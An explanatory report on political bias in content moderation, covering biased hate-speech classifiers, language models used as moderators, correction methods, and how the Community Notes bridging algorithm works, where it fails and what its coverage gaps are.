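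The neutral classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, of 84.8%, compared with 83.1% for the left-wing classifier and 78.7% for the right-wing one. For example, one offensive tweet mocked *Gutmenschen*, a contemptuous German word for do-gooders that is popular on the radical right. The left-wing and neutral classifiers rated the tweet just over 50% likely to be offensive. The right-wing classifier rated it 9% likely, because the word appeared more often in tweets labelled harmless in its training data. The left-wing classifier gave a 96% probability of being offensive to a harmless remark that Angela Merkel would be long gone if Germans could elect their chancellor directly.

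The lower score for the right-wing classifier doesn't establish that right-wing bias does more damage. Wich and colleagues acknowledge that much of the offensive material may have been right-wing hate speech, which would be harder to tell apart from other right-wing tweets. The three classifiers were also tested on different inoffensive tweets, so their scores don't measure performance on the same posts.

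The clearest early evidence that a model can inherit bias from real labels concerns race. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. One classifier wrongly labeled as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. But its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

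Some of the bias probably came from annotators who misread the dialect. When the researchers asked new annotators whether such tweets could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers told annotators the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Better instructions can therefore reduce bias before it reaches the model, at least when the bias comes from missing context.

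Political views also affect these ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts. More conservative participants gave lower racism ratings to posts with anti-Black content (a correlation of –0.44) and slightly higher offensiveness ratings to posts that merely contained swear words (0.17). The researchers then compared ratings of 571 posts with the scores of Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier. On anti-Black posts, its scores matched the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs (a correlation of 0.29) slightly better than those of other people (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers described this part as a pilot study, so it is weak evidence about which group the classifier resembled.

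Training on moderators' decisions can teach a model their political preferences more directly. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) collected more than 2.8 million comments that moderators in 100 Reddit communities had removed in 2016 and 2017. They trained one classifier per community, then ran all 100 on the removed comments. Among the comments that at least 85 classifiers marked for removal, they identified eight kinds of violation. Most were familiar, such as racist and homophobic hate speech or personal attacks, but one was "opposing political views around Donald Trump".

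Whether moderators removed comments for or against Trump depended on the community. At least 85 classifiers agreed on these comments, so they can't all have favored the same side as their own moderators. They may have learned that arguments about Trump tend to be removed, whoever starts them. The researchers suggest that moderators removed such comments for derailing discussions. A platform that used the classifiers elsewhere could still suppress ordinary political disagreement.

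*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) studied how people respond to news about LGBTQ+ issues, and trained separate language models on labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The models reproduced political biases in their labels, including some Republican annotators' trans-exclusionary stance. Existing models agreed with Democrats and independents about equally well, but less with Republicans. Those existing models may lean away from Republicans, or the Republican labels may have been less consistent and so harder to match.

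### Language models as moderators

A language model can rate every post on a platform, including those that no user would report. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Haiku to rate every comment in Civil Comments, a large public dataset, on a scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The probability of a flag then no longer depends on whether anyone sees a comment or chooses to report it. It still depends on the model's judgement, which can favour one side.

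Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, deliberately gave models political leanings. They had six models answer a political questionnaire while playing characters from a collection of 200,000 short descriptions, and picked the characters with the most extreme answers. Playing each of these characters, the models then judged the same hateful and harmless material, including posts about ethnic, religious and other groups, as well as memes.

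When researchers told models to play ideologically extreme characters, overall accuracy hardly changed, but characters on different sides differed in how readily they called content harmful. In larger models, characters with the same ideology agreed more with each other, and characters with opposite ideologies agreed less. In a separate test on political content, the models tended to defend their assigned side and play down the harm in attacks on its opponents. This resembles the ingroup bias in human flags. But because the models were told to play extreme characters, the experiment measures how easily a prompt can make a moderator partisan, not how partisan the models are without such a prompt.

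*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses a method much like the one in the flagging experiments. It keeps a hateful sentence the same and changes only the group it attacks, across seven protected groups. All four language models in the study had a balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on hateful and harmless content, of more than 95% on the main benchmark. Even so, changing the group reversed the verdict on some of the hateful sentences:

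| Model | Hateful sentence patterns with a reversed verdict |
|---|---|
| Hy4 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek | 6.2% |
| GLM | 2.2% |
| MiniMax | 0.9% |

Models with almost the same accuracy can therefore treat groups very differently. The groups tested were not political parties, so these results don't show whether the models also protect one party more than the other. A platform could easily check by running the same test with "Republicans" and "Democrats" as the targets.

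### Reweighting by the probability of a flag

If a platform knew how likely each comment was to get a flag, it could correct for selective labels by giving rarely flagged kinds of comment more weight in training:

Weight = 1 / P(flag)

In the example with 10,000 comments, the supporter flags 50.5% of the abuse, so each confirmed case gets a weight of 1.98, and the 101 cases count as 200. The supporter flags 2% of the criticism, so each of those comments gets a weight of 50, and the 196 comments count as 9,800. The weighted sample has the same make-up as the full set. The opponent's flags lead to the same totals with different weights, which removes the difference between the two readers.

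This works so neatly because the calculation uses separate probabilities for abuse and criticism. A real platform has to estimate the probabilities from what it can record, such as a comment's wording, topic and audience. In the worst case, these features don't distinguish abuse from criticism at all. Every flagged comment then gets the same weight:

10,000 / 297 = 33.7

The 101 abusive comments would count as about 3,400, although there are only 200 abusive comments in total. Reweighting is therefore most reliable when the platform can already recognise most of the abuse, which makes it less useful for finding kinds of abuse the platform has missed.

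Reweighting also fails for comments that nobody would flag. If a post circulates only among people who like it, its probability of being flagged is close to zero, and there may be no flagged example to give more weight to. A very low probability is almost as bad. At 0.1%, one flagged comment represents 1,000 comments, so a reviewer's mistake on it counts 1,000 times. Capping the weights makes the results more stable but brings back some of the bias.

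Dividing the number of flags by the number of views is simpler, and platforms have the data to do it. This corrects for how many people saw a post, but not for their politics or their willingness to report. A post with 1,000 views from supporters and one with 1,000 views from opponents would still get very different flag rates.

### Auditing what nobody flagged

In a random audit, reviewers check a random sample of unflagged posts, and the platform adds their verdicts to the training data. The platform sets the sampling probability itself, so it knows the correct weights and doesn't have to estimate which users would have flagged which posts. The audit also interrupts the feedback loop, because the classifier has no influence on which posts the reviewers see.

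The main drawback is the number of posts an auditor must check. Less than 1% of the tweets in Jiménez-Durán's random sample were hateful, so 10,000 checks produced fewer than 100 hateful examples. Comparing two parties takes far more checks. Suppose the supporter of party A in the earlier example also reads 10,000 comments about party B and flags them at the rates for the other side. About 1.02% of the unflagged comments about A and 1.14% of those about B would be abusive. An auditor would need to check nearly 120,000 unflagged comments about each party, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. An audit of a few thousand posts could find a large disparity but would probably miss one this small.

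Auditors can save work by sampling more heavily from posts with high classifier scores and weighting the results accordingly. But if the classifier gives very low scores to a certain kind of abuse, reviewers will rarely sample those posts. The platform therefore still needs to check some low-scoring posts, and a single abusive one can change the estimate considerably because each carries a large weight.

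Random sampling doesn't settle what counts as harmful. Jiménez-Durán's estimates of the share of posts containing hate speech ranged from 0.1% to 5.6%, depending on the measure. If most reviewers lean one way, that will affect the audit as it would any other set of labels. Having reviewers from both parties check the same posts, and publishing each party's results separately, would show how much the estimate depends on who does the checking.

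## How bridging algorithms pool ratings from opposing sides

A platform that collects ratings from both parties has to combine them into one decision. If it counts votes, the party with more raters wins. Having equal numbers of raters doesn't solve this if one party's members each rate three times as many notes.

In this invented example, fifteen raters from one camp and five from another judge two corrective notes. A "somewhat helpful" rating counts as half, so five people can give a note 70%.

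| | Larger camp (15 raters) | Smaller camp (5 raters) | All 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% helpful | 0% helpful | 75% helpful |
| Note B | 70% helpful | 70% helpful | 70% helpful |

Note A wins the vote, although everyone in the smaller camp rejected it. Raising the threshold creates other problems. During the Birdwatch pilot, a note needed 84% "helpful" ratings, so both of these notes would have failed. A camp with 17 of the 20 raters could still have approved any note without the other camp's support, and any camp with more than 16% of the raters could have blocked every note it disliked.

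The bridging algorithm that replaced this rule also considers which raters usually disagree with each other.

### From a supermajority to bridging

In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues date the idea for the programme to late 2019. Platforms then relied on their own staff or on professional fact-checkers, who often took days to check a claim and whom many users distrusted. The team showed people mock-ups of notes on posts about Covid, Donald Trump and Nancy Pelosi, and the notes appealed to people on both sides.

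The pilot started in January 2021 with 500 contributors and used the 84% rule. Its notes appeared only on a separate site because the team didn't know how good they would be. The team used the pilot's ratings to test several replacements for the rule, including variants of PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links they receive. The bridging algorithm did best. It was also harder to manipulate, which mattered because Twitter was publishing both the code and the ratings.

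Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the algorithm and its first tests in *Birdwatch*. They credit the name "bridging-based ranking" to a new field of research and cite a 2022 white paper by Aviv Ovadya that lists Birdwatch as an example. Related ideas already existed. One research group had ranked Twitter users by whether members of both parties liked their tweets. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, sorts participants into opinion groups and highlights statements that all the groups support. Birdwatch places each rater on a continuous scale instead of in a group.

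### The Community Notes model

The algorithm predicts how each rater will judge each note:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| iᵤ | How lenient rater *u* is compared with other raters |
| iₙ | The *note intercept*: how helpful raters find note *n* beyond what the other terms explain |
| fᵤ | The rater's viewpoint, as a position on a scale |
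| fₙ | The note's viewpoint on the same scale |

The product fᵤ · fₙ raises the predicted rating when the rater's and note's factors have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The model therefore already predicts that partisans will approve of notes from their own side, so their approval raises a note's intercept only slightly.

Community Notes uses *matrix factorisation*, a technique that online shops and streaming services use to predict what a customer will like. Such a service would use the sum of all the model's terms to choose different notes for different people, but Community Notes scores each note by its intercept alone, which is the same for everyone.

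Nobody enters the raters' politics or the notes' quality. The computer starts with rough values for all the terms and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating – predicted rating)² + penalties on large values

With a few simplifications, the example with 20 raters can be worked out by hand. Suppose the model has placed the larger camp at fᵤ = 1 and the smaller one at fᵤ = –1. Ignore the penalties for now, and set μ and the raters' leniency to zero. The predictions then fit best when they equal each camp's average rating:

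Note A: iₙ + fₙ = 1 and iₙ – fₙ = 0, so iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0.5

Note B: iₙ + fₙ = 0.7 and iₙ – fₙ = 0.7, so iₙ = 0.7 and fₙ = 0

Note B now scores higher, 0.7 to 0.5. In this simplified case the intercept is halfway between the two camps' averages, so adding a hundred raters to the larger camp wouldn't change it if they voted like the first fifteen. Mosleh and Rand calculated their politically balanced ratings of news sites the same way, but they asked people for their party, while Community Notes infers the camps from the ratings.

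In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 counted as "currently rated helpful", and Twitter could show it under the post. A note at –0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and notes in between needed more ratings. Note A, with an intercept of 0.5, would count as helpful, but only because the example sets μ to zero. If μ were 0.2, note A's intercept would be 0.3 and note B's would be 0.5, so only note B would count as helpful.

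### What the penalties add

The penalties, which statisticians call *regularisation*, pull every term towards zero unless the ratings give good reason for a larger value. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on μ and the intercepts at 0.15 and the penalty on the viewpoint terms at 0.03:

0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The difference matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose five people at fᵤ = 1 all call a note helpful, and nobody from the other camp has seen it. The ratings fit equally well if the note is excellent (iₙ = 1, fₙ = 0) or if it merely flatters that camp (iₙ = 0, fₙ = 1). With equal penalties, the model would split the credit evenly, at about 0.5 each. Because the intercept costs five times as much, the total is smallest when fₙ is five times as large as iₙ:

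iₙ ≈ 0.17 and fₙ ≈ 0.83

The note's intercept is well below 0.40, and more helpful ratings from the same side can't raise it above about 0.17. If five people at fᵤ = –1 also rate the note helpful, the viewpoint term can no longer explain the ratings, and the intercept rises to nearly 1.

Regularisation also makes the model cautious about notes with few ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, show that, with the viewpoints held fixed, the intercept is

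iₙ = sum of adjusted ratings / (number of ratings + λ)

where an adjusted rating is what remains after subtracting μ, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term, and λ is the size of the penalty. With an invented λ of 1, five adjusted ratings that average 0.45 give an intercept of 0.375, while fifty with the same average give 0.44. The same caution applies to raters. A newcomer starts near the middle of the scale, and the model treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes to show otherwise. As Goyal and colleagues warn, this makes a partisan newcomer look like the sort of impartial judge whose opinion matters most.

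The penalties don't completely cancel the advantage of numbers, because the scale's zero point can move. If the model placed the larger camp at 0.5 and the smaller one at –1.5, the intercepts in the example would be 0.75 for note A and 0.70 for note B, the same as in the vote. The penalty on viewpoints encourages this shift, since it brings most raters closer to zero. The heavier penalty on intercepts discourages it, because notes that only one camp likes would then get intercepts further from zero. Which penalty has the stronger effect depends on the data, so a large majority may keep some influence over the scores.

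Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavy penalty to favour precision over coverage, because they thought that showing poor notes would harm the programme more than leaving good ones out. The data were also sparse, with a median of four ratings per note. They kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, which left 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters.

### The axis need not be party politics

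The model learns the viewpoint scale only from who agrees with whom, so a positive number has no fixed political meaning, and reversing all the signs would leave every prediction unchanged. If raters disagreed mainly about football clubs, the model would reward notes that appeal to fans of rival clubs, and a note could pass with support from only one political party.

In practice the scale seems to follow politics closely. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared the scale with independent estimates of political ideology in 13 countries, using 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They found that it captured the main political divides and that the algorithm leaves many polarising posts without a visible note.

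A single scale can still miss a second disagreement that cuts across the first. Adding another dimension to the 2022 model reduced its typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so the team kept one dimension. Goyal and colleagues defend this choice partly by noting that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But contributors now come from many countries, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the model with more dimensions to examine which notes get published and which communities go uncovered.

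Baxter argues in the interview that people who have often disagreed tend to agree on a note only when it is accurate. Typical examples are notes that identify a video as footage of an older war. Research on sources offers some support. According to *Two Fault Lines*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) found that the odds of a "helpful" rating were 2.33 times as high for notes that linked to an outside source, and that raters gave lower ratings to notes that cited highly biased sources on either side. Agreement is still only indirect evidence of accuracy, since both camps can make the same mistake.

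### Filters and later safeguards

The 2022 algorithm ran twice. After the first run, it gave the notes provisional labels and checked each rater's early ratings against them. Raters stayed in only if at least 66% of the ratings that counted matched the labels. Raters who had written notes also needed five times as many helpful notes as unhelpful ones. These filters removed about half the raters and half the ratings, and the second run used the rest. The filters should keep out careless and malicious raters, but they could also exclude someone who is often right when most people are wrong.

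X has added further checks. According to the documentation published with its code (X, 2025), a note must meet a higher standard to be shown if unexpectedly many raters mark it "incorrect", especially raters whom the model rated unlikely to do so. If the signal is strong enough, X doesn't show the note. A rule added in February 2025 rejects notes that both sides dislike. It applies when a note has at least three raters on each side of the scale, with average helpfulness of at most 0.4 on each side and at most 0.3 across the two.

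X also runs several versions of the model on different sets of ratings. The core version covers countries where the programme is well established, such as the United States. Another covers countries where the programme is newer, and separate versions handle particular topics. The topic versions skip the rater filter because they have too few ratings to discard any.

The first people to rate a note may all come from one side, so X waits at least 30 minutes before showing it. A second model checks for signs that the note will soon lose its helpful status, such as a sudden burst of ratings or a lack of variety in the raters' viewpoints. This model can extend the delay to as long as 180 minutes, according to a March 2025 update from X, but the matrix factorisation still determines the outcome.

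Goyal and colleagues propose a larger change. The standard model gives all raters equal influence on a note's intercept once it has accounted for their leniency and viewpoint, even if some of them click almost at random. Their version multiplies the intercept by a new term, ρᵤ, for how closely a rater's judgements follow note quality:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ · iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The new model was tested on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, measured as closeness to the score a note eventually gets from a large number of ratings. Simulated attacks by coordinated raters also moved its scores less. The test therefore shows that the new model gets close to a note's eventual score with fewer ratings, but it can't show whether that score is correct.

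### Tests on Twitter users

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed random samples of its users outside the Birdwatch programme. They chose between algorithms using a survey of 7,387 people in December 2021, then evaluated the chosen one using a survey of 15,935 people in April 2022. They randomly assigned people to see a potentially misleading tweet either alone or with a note, and asked them whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim and with the note's. They asked a separate group whether the note was helpful.

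In the April survey, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet. The agreement figures below are calculated from the researchers' published regression coefficients, and the helpfulness figures are the researchers' own estimates.

| | Agree with the tweet: without / with note | Agree with the note's claim: without / with note | Found the note helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
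| Democrats | 33% / 22% | 38% / 72% | 78% |
| Independents | 27% / 19% | 35% / 57% | 53% |
| Republicans | 27% / 19% | 36% / 54% | 48% |

The notes reduced agreement with the tweets among both Democrats and Republicans, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. But agreement with the note's claim rose by 34 percentage points among Democrats and 18 among Republicans, and Democrats were also much more likely to find the note helpful. Support from both sides of the scale evidently doesn't mean equal support in the wider public.

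In the December comparison with supermajority voting, notes that passed the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, no better than the average for all notes in the survey. Notes chosen by matrix factorisation made people 41% less likely to agree. The share of people who found the notes helpful also rose, from 71% to 75% among Democrats and from 35% to 47% among Republicans.

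The gain among Republicans is what a bridging algorithm should produce, but it could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the 47% was more than 12 points. The team had also used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, and the top scorer in such a comparison often does well partly by luck. The smaller effect in April fits that explanation, though the April survey also included notes with intercepts as low as 0.30. That survey didn't include the supermajority rule, so it could not confirm the comparison.

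For ethical reasons, the researchers removed three notes from each survey that were misleading or contained factual errors, so the surveys measure how well accurate notes inform people, not how often the algorithm would choose a false one. When participants rated the tweet's accuracy instead of their agreement with its claim, the notes had no significant effect. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept a factual correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

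Twitter then tested the notes on its site between July and September 2022, randomly assigning some US users to see notes under tweets and others not to. Over three two-week periods, users who could see the notes liked the tweets 28–34% less often and retweeted them 28–30% less often.

### Effects on sharing and trust

An experiment that randomizes individual users can't measure how much a note slows a post's overall spread, because each user who doesn't share the post also keeps it from their followers. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, therefore tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023. Contributors had proposed notes on all of them, and X displayed a note on 6,757. For each of these, the researchers built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of posts without a displayed note that had spread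 in the same way until the note appeared. They compared the two over the next 48 hours.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | –46.1% | –11.6% |
| Likes | –44.1% | –13.3% |
| Replies | –21.9% | –6.9% |
| Views | –13.5% | –5.5% |

The figures in the last column are much smaller because most notes arrived after a post had done much of its spreading. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post reduced its total reposts by about 25%, while those that took more than 47 hours reduced them by only 0.1%. Delay may also explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no drop in engagement when the programme expanded. That study compared tweets from before the expansion with tweets from after it, rather than tracking individual tweets before and after they received a note,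 so it was less likely to detect a late effect.

The synthetic control estimates depend on the assumption that posts with and without a displayed note would otherwise have kept spreading alike. This is uncertain because raters from both sides had endorsed a note only on the posts where one was displayed. However, the results held when the researchers compared only posts whose proposed notes had scored well, and a test with a false start time showed no effect, as expected.

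Slaughter and colleagues found that after a note appeared, further reposts fell by 55.1% for right-leaning posts and 41.8% for left-leaning ones. They had reason to expect a smaller drop for right-leaning posts, because Republicans are less likely to rate notes as helpful. The posts may have differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to politics alone, but there is no sign here that notes fail with conservative audiences.

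Notes can also make discussions angrier. Research covered by Mohammadi and colleagues found 13.2% more anger and 16.0% more moral outrage in replies after a note appeared, and the effects were stronger on political posts.

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts and marked the misleading ones with either a simple warning or a note that explained the problem. People on both the left and the right trusted the notes more. The researchers attribute this mainly to the explanation, not to greater trust in ordinary users as fact-checkers, so the result may have little to do with bridging. A well-written note from a professional might have earned similar trust.

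### Adoption by other platforms

YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since launched similar programmes. Meta announced its version in January 2025. Contributors who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful before it appears. Meta explains in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) that its algorithm calculates separate scores for helpfulness and consensus, then combines them. The helpfulness score counts "helpful" ratings from contributors who have rated a minimum number of notes. X's model has no separate consensus score, because a high intercept already requires support from both sides.

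According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company has begun testing the programme in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico, Argentina and Colombia. It plans to replace third-party fact-checking there once it is confident that the notes work. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, has listed factors to guide the choice of countries, but it hasn't assessed how well the notes work in the United States.

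Goyal and colleagues call X's programme "uniquely transparent", because outsiders can follow the whole process from raw ratings to displayed notes. For example, researchers can rerun the algorithm to check which side's notes it favours.

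## Where bridging falls short

X's bridging algorithm leaves about nine in ten proposed notes unpublished. Many of these notes are poor, but others are accurate corrections that too few people rated or that one side rejected. The ratings also come mostly from a small, unusually partisan group, and a determined minority can influence which notes appear.

### A small group supplies most of the ratings

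Nudo and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings that 1.3 million people gave between January 2021 and December 2025, and found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person contributes almost everything, was 0.78. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022, as the programme grew, and has stayed at about 0.8 since.

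Active raters also tend to keep rating notes on the same people's posts. As someone rated more notes, the number of different post authors involved levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random.

X doesn't publish its raters' politics, so Nudo and colleagues inferred them from the ratings. They used the notes for which Renault and colleagues had already identified the post author's party, which account for about 10% of all ratings. If a note called a Republican's post misleading, they counted a "helpful" rating as a point for the Democrats and a "not helpful" rating as a point for the Republicans. For notes that defended a post, they did the reverse. Everyone with at least 30 such ratings then got a score between –1 (Democrat) and 1 (Republican):

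Leaning = (points for Republicans – points for Democrats) / all ratings

The average was –0.08, so the raters were fairly balanced overall. But they fell into two groups that were further apart among the most active tenth than among the least active. The most active tenth also leaned towards the Republican end.

Unfair raters and selective raters can get the same score. Someone who reads only Republicans' posts and approves 100 accurate notes on them scores –1 without misjudging any of them. The busiest raters concentrate on a limited set of authors, so some of their apparent polarisation may come from what they choose to read.

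The researchers reran X's published algorithm without its busiest raters. Removing the top ten hid 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%), and another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status. The paper's abstract attributes the instability to "a few dozen" users, but the simulations didn't test any number between 10 and 100. With 10,000 raters removed, the most tested, only 69% of the notes rated "not helpful" in either the original run or the new one had that rating in both. The paper gives 10,000 raters as 0.007% of the total, but they are about 0.8% of the 1.3 million raters.

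These changes don't have to be political, because removing anyone's ratings will push some notes below the threshold. The algorithm scores notes conservatively when they have few ratings. Deleting the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the effect depends on who the raters are. The simulation also assumes that nobody else would have rated the notes in place of the removed raters, and it couldn't reproduce every feature of X's live system.

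Nudo and colleagues suggest capping each person's activity or giving very active raters less weight. Either change would reduce the influence of a few people but could also leave more notes without enough ratings to appear.

### Biased and coordinated raters

Researchers can't use real ratings to measure how often the algorithm makes a mistake, because nobody knows for certain which notes deserve to appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore ran the algorithm on artificial data in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They gave each simulated note a true level of helpfulness and a political leaning, and each rater a leaning and a degree of leniency. They then compared the algorithm's decisions with those it would have made using the true values.

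When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved to appear. The researchers then simulated 20,000 notes with about 92 ratings each on average, spread as unevenly as on X. Even with honest raters, the algorithm withheld 30–40% of the deserving notes under the mildest conditions and more than 40% under most others. The share exceeded 80% when raters differed greatly in how lenient they were. Errors also increased when people mostly rated notes that leaned their own way, and fell when they rated notes from the other side.

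Some of the notes that did appear were also poor. When notes were highly partisan, almost 80% of those displayed fell below the threshold. That figure may overstate the problem, because a note that barely misses the threshold counts as a full error. Under the mildest conditions, the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those that should have appeared.

Truong and colleagues also added raters who deliberately voted down good notes. When these raters targeted only notes with one political leaning, they could suppress nearly all of those notes, while notes with the opposite leaning appeared as usual. This required them to make up 5–20% of the crowd, depending on how polarised the other raters were. Training data drawn from the displayed notes would then contain almost none of the targeted side's corrections.

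A takeover of X's whole programme is unlikely, because even five per cent of its raters would be about 65,000 people. A campaign against notes on a few politicians needs far fewer. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that five accounts worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party. An unusually high share of the notes disappeared from 84 posts by the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others linked to the party. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts.

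The five accounts may not have caused all of these removals. Ordinary supporters are also likely to oppose notes on a prime minister's posts during an election, and some of the group's objections to the notes were correct. The group also failed to remove some of its targets. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by members of X's team, confirms that coordinated raters can manipulate the core algorithm and reports that X has since added protections against this.

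### Most notes never appear

By January 2025, 88% of all notes on X still needed more ratings, according to Selvam and colleagues. X had rated about 8% "helpful" and only 4% "not helpful". The share of notes that X displayed peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025, Truong and colleagues report. It has since recovered somewhat. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) counts 91,670 displayed notes among the 857,256 that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, or 10.7%. Meta displays about 6% of its notes. The notes that do appear on X have taken an average of 26 hours to do so.

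Many notes remain unapproved because they have too few ratings, even if those ratings are good. The algorithm requires a higher average from notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte calculates that a note with 100 ratings passes if they average about 0.44, after adjustment for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, while a note with ten ratings needs an average of 0.76.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed all but one check in a reconstruction of X's core algorithm. About a third would have passed the remaining check if they had received more ratings of the same quality. But among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third day.

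Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already published. The comparison covers eight measures, including the support and opposition from each side of the viewpoint scale. The rule also includes safeguards, such as checking that one additional strongly negative rating wouldn't change the outcome. In a test on the 857,256 notes, the rule would have added 35,945 to those X displayed, a 39% increase. It was typically 0.9 hours faster for notes that both systems published, so it would help more by publishing additional notes than by publishing notes sooner.

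X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, and Laprevotte used their ratings to check the quality of the additions. About 86% of the ratings for the additions were "helpful", compared with 87% for notes that only X's system published and 92% for notes that both published. The new rule therefore seems to find many good notes that X leaves out. But it can't do much for a note that one side rejects because, like X's system, it requires support from both sides.

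#### False claims about the 2026 midterms

Political falsehoods often go without a note. In October 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, looked at posts on X that spread false claims about the US midterm elections and found no note on 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. One false claim was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk had promoted at least four of the claims, and none of his posts had a note.

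NewsGuard describes the 93% figure as the share of false claims without a note, but it is the share of posts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that the posts spread 27 different claims, and that posts about 23 of them had no notes. The share of claims without a note is therefore 85%.

Coverage was very low either way, but NewsGuard started from falsehoods it had identified itself, so the result may not apply to less prominent claims or to other topics. Some posts without a visible note may have had several proposed notes, and some may have received a visible note after NewsGuard checked. Readers also can't tell from the headline figure whether coverage was worse for one party's falsehoods.

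The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit and frequent critic of X, found a similar problem two years earlier. In its sample of 283 misleading posts about the US elections, 209 (74%) had accurate notes written by contributors that X had not displayed (Fortune, 2024). The two samples are too different to conclude that coverage got worse.

Critics of Community Notes have complained about posts that don't have a note. Keith Coleman, who runs the program, responded in 2024 that notes are effective because of their quality, as quoted in Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*. He pointed to research in which people were 60% less likely to share posts with a note and authors deleted such posts more often. This is a good argument for a high threshold, since poor notes could damage trust in all the others, but it doesn't address the posts without notes.

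The choice of topics widens the gap. In a sample from the 2024 election, Poynter (2024) found that the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and relatively uncontroversial. Another 41 notes corrected spam about X's "like" button turning into a ballot box. Hundreds of checkable claims in X's "Election Integrity Community" had no note.

Meta's programme looked better in the midterms, though the evidence is of a different kind. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the vote. An AI model sorted them by topic, and Mantzarlis agreed with 90% of the labels in a manual check. About a quarter (1,669) were about US politics. Some of these corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's professional fact-checkers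 had not been allowed to flag. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

NewsGuard started with false posts and counted how many had a note, while Mantzarlis started with displayed notes and examined what they said. These results therefore don't show that Meta covers political falsehoods better than X. Meta publishes only successful notes, so outsiders can't count the ones that failed. A fair comparison would need a sample of false posts from Meta's platforms as well.

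### Agreement without truth, and truth without agreement

Baxter's argument that agreement between opponents is a sign of accuracy holds best when neither side wants the false claim to be true. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) finds that notes work well against scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images, but describes a case in which they failed completely.

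After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The claim came from a screenshot of an automated results feed, which had added the votes for some candidates 60 seconds before it added Pratt's. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates. The county's records were public, and the Trump administration's prosecutor in Los Angeles reviewed them and called the claim false.

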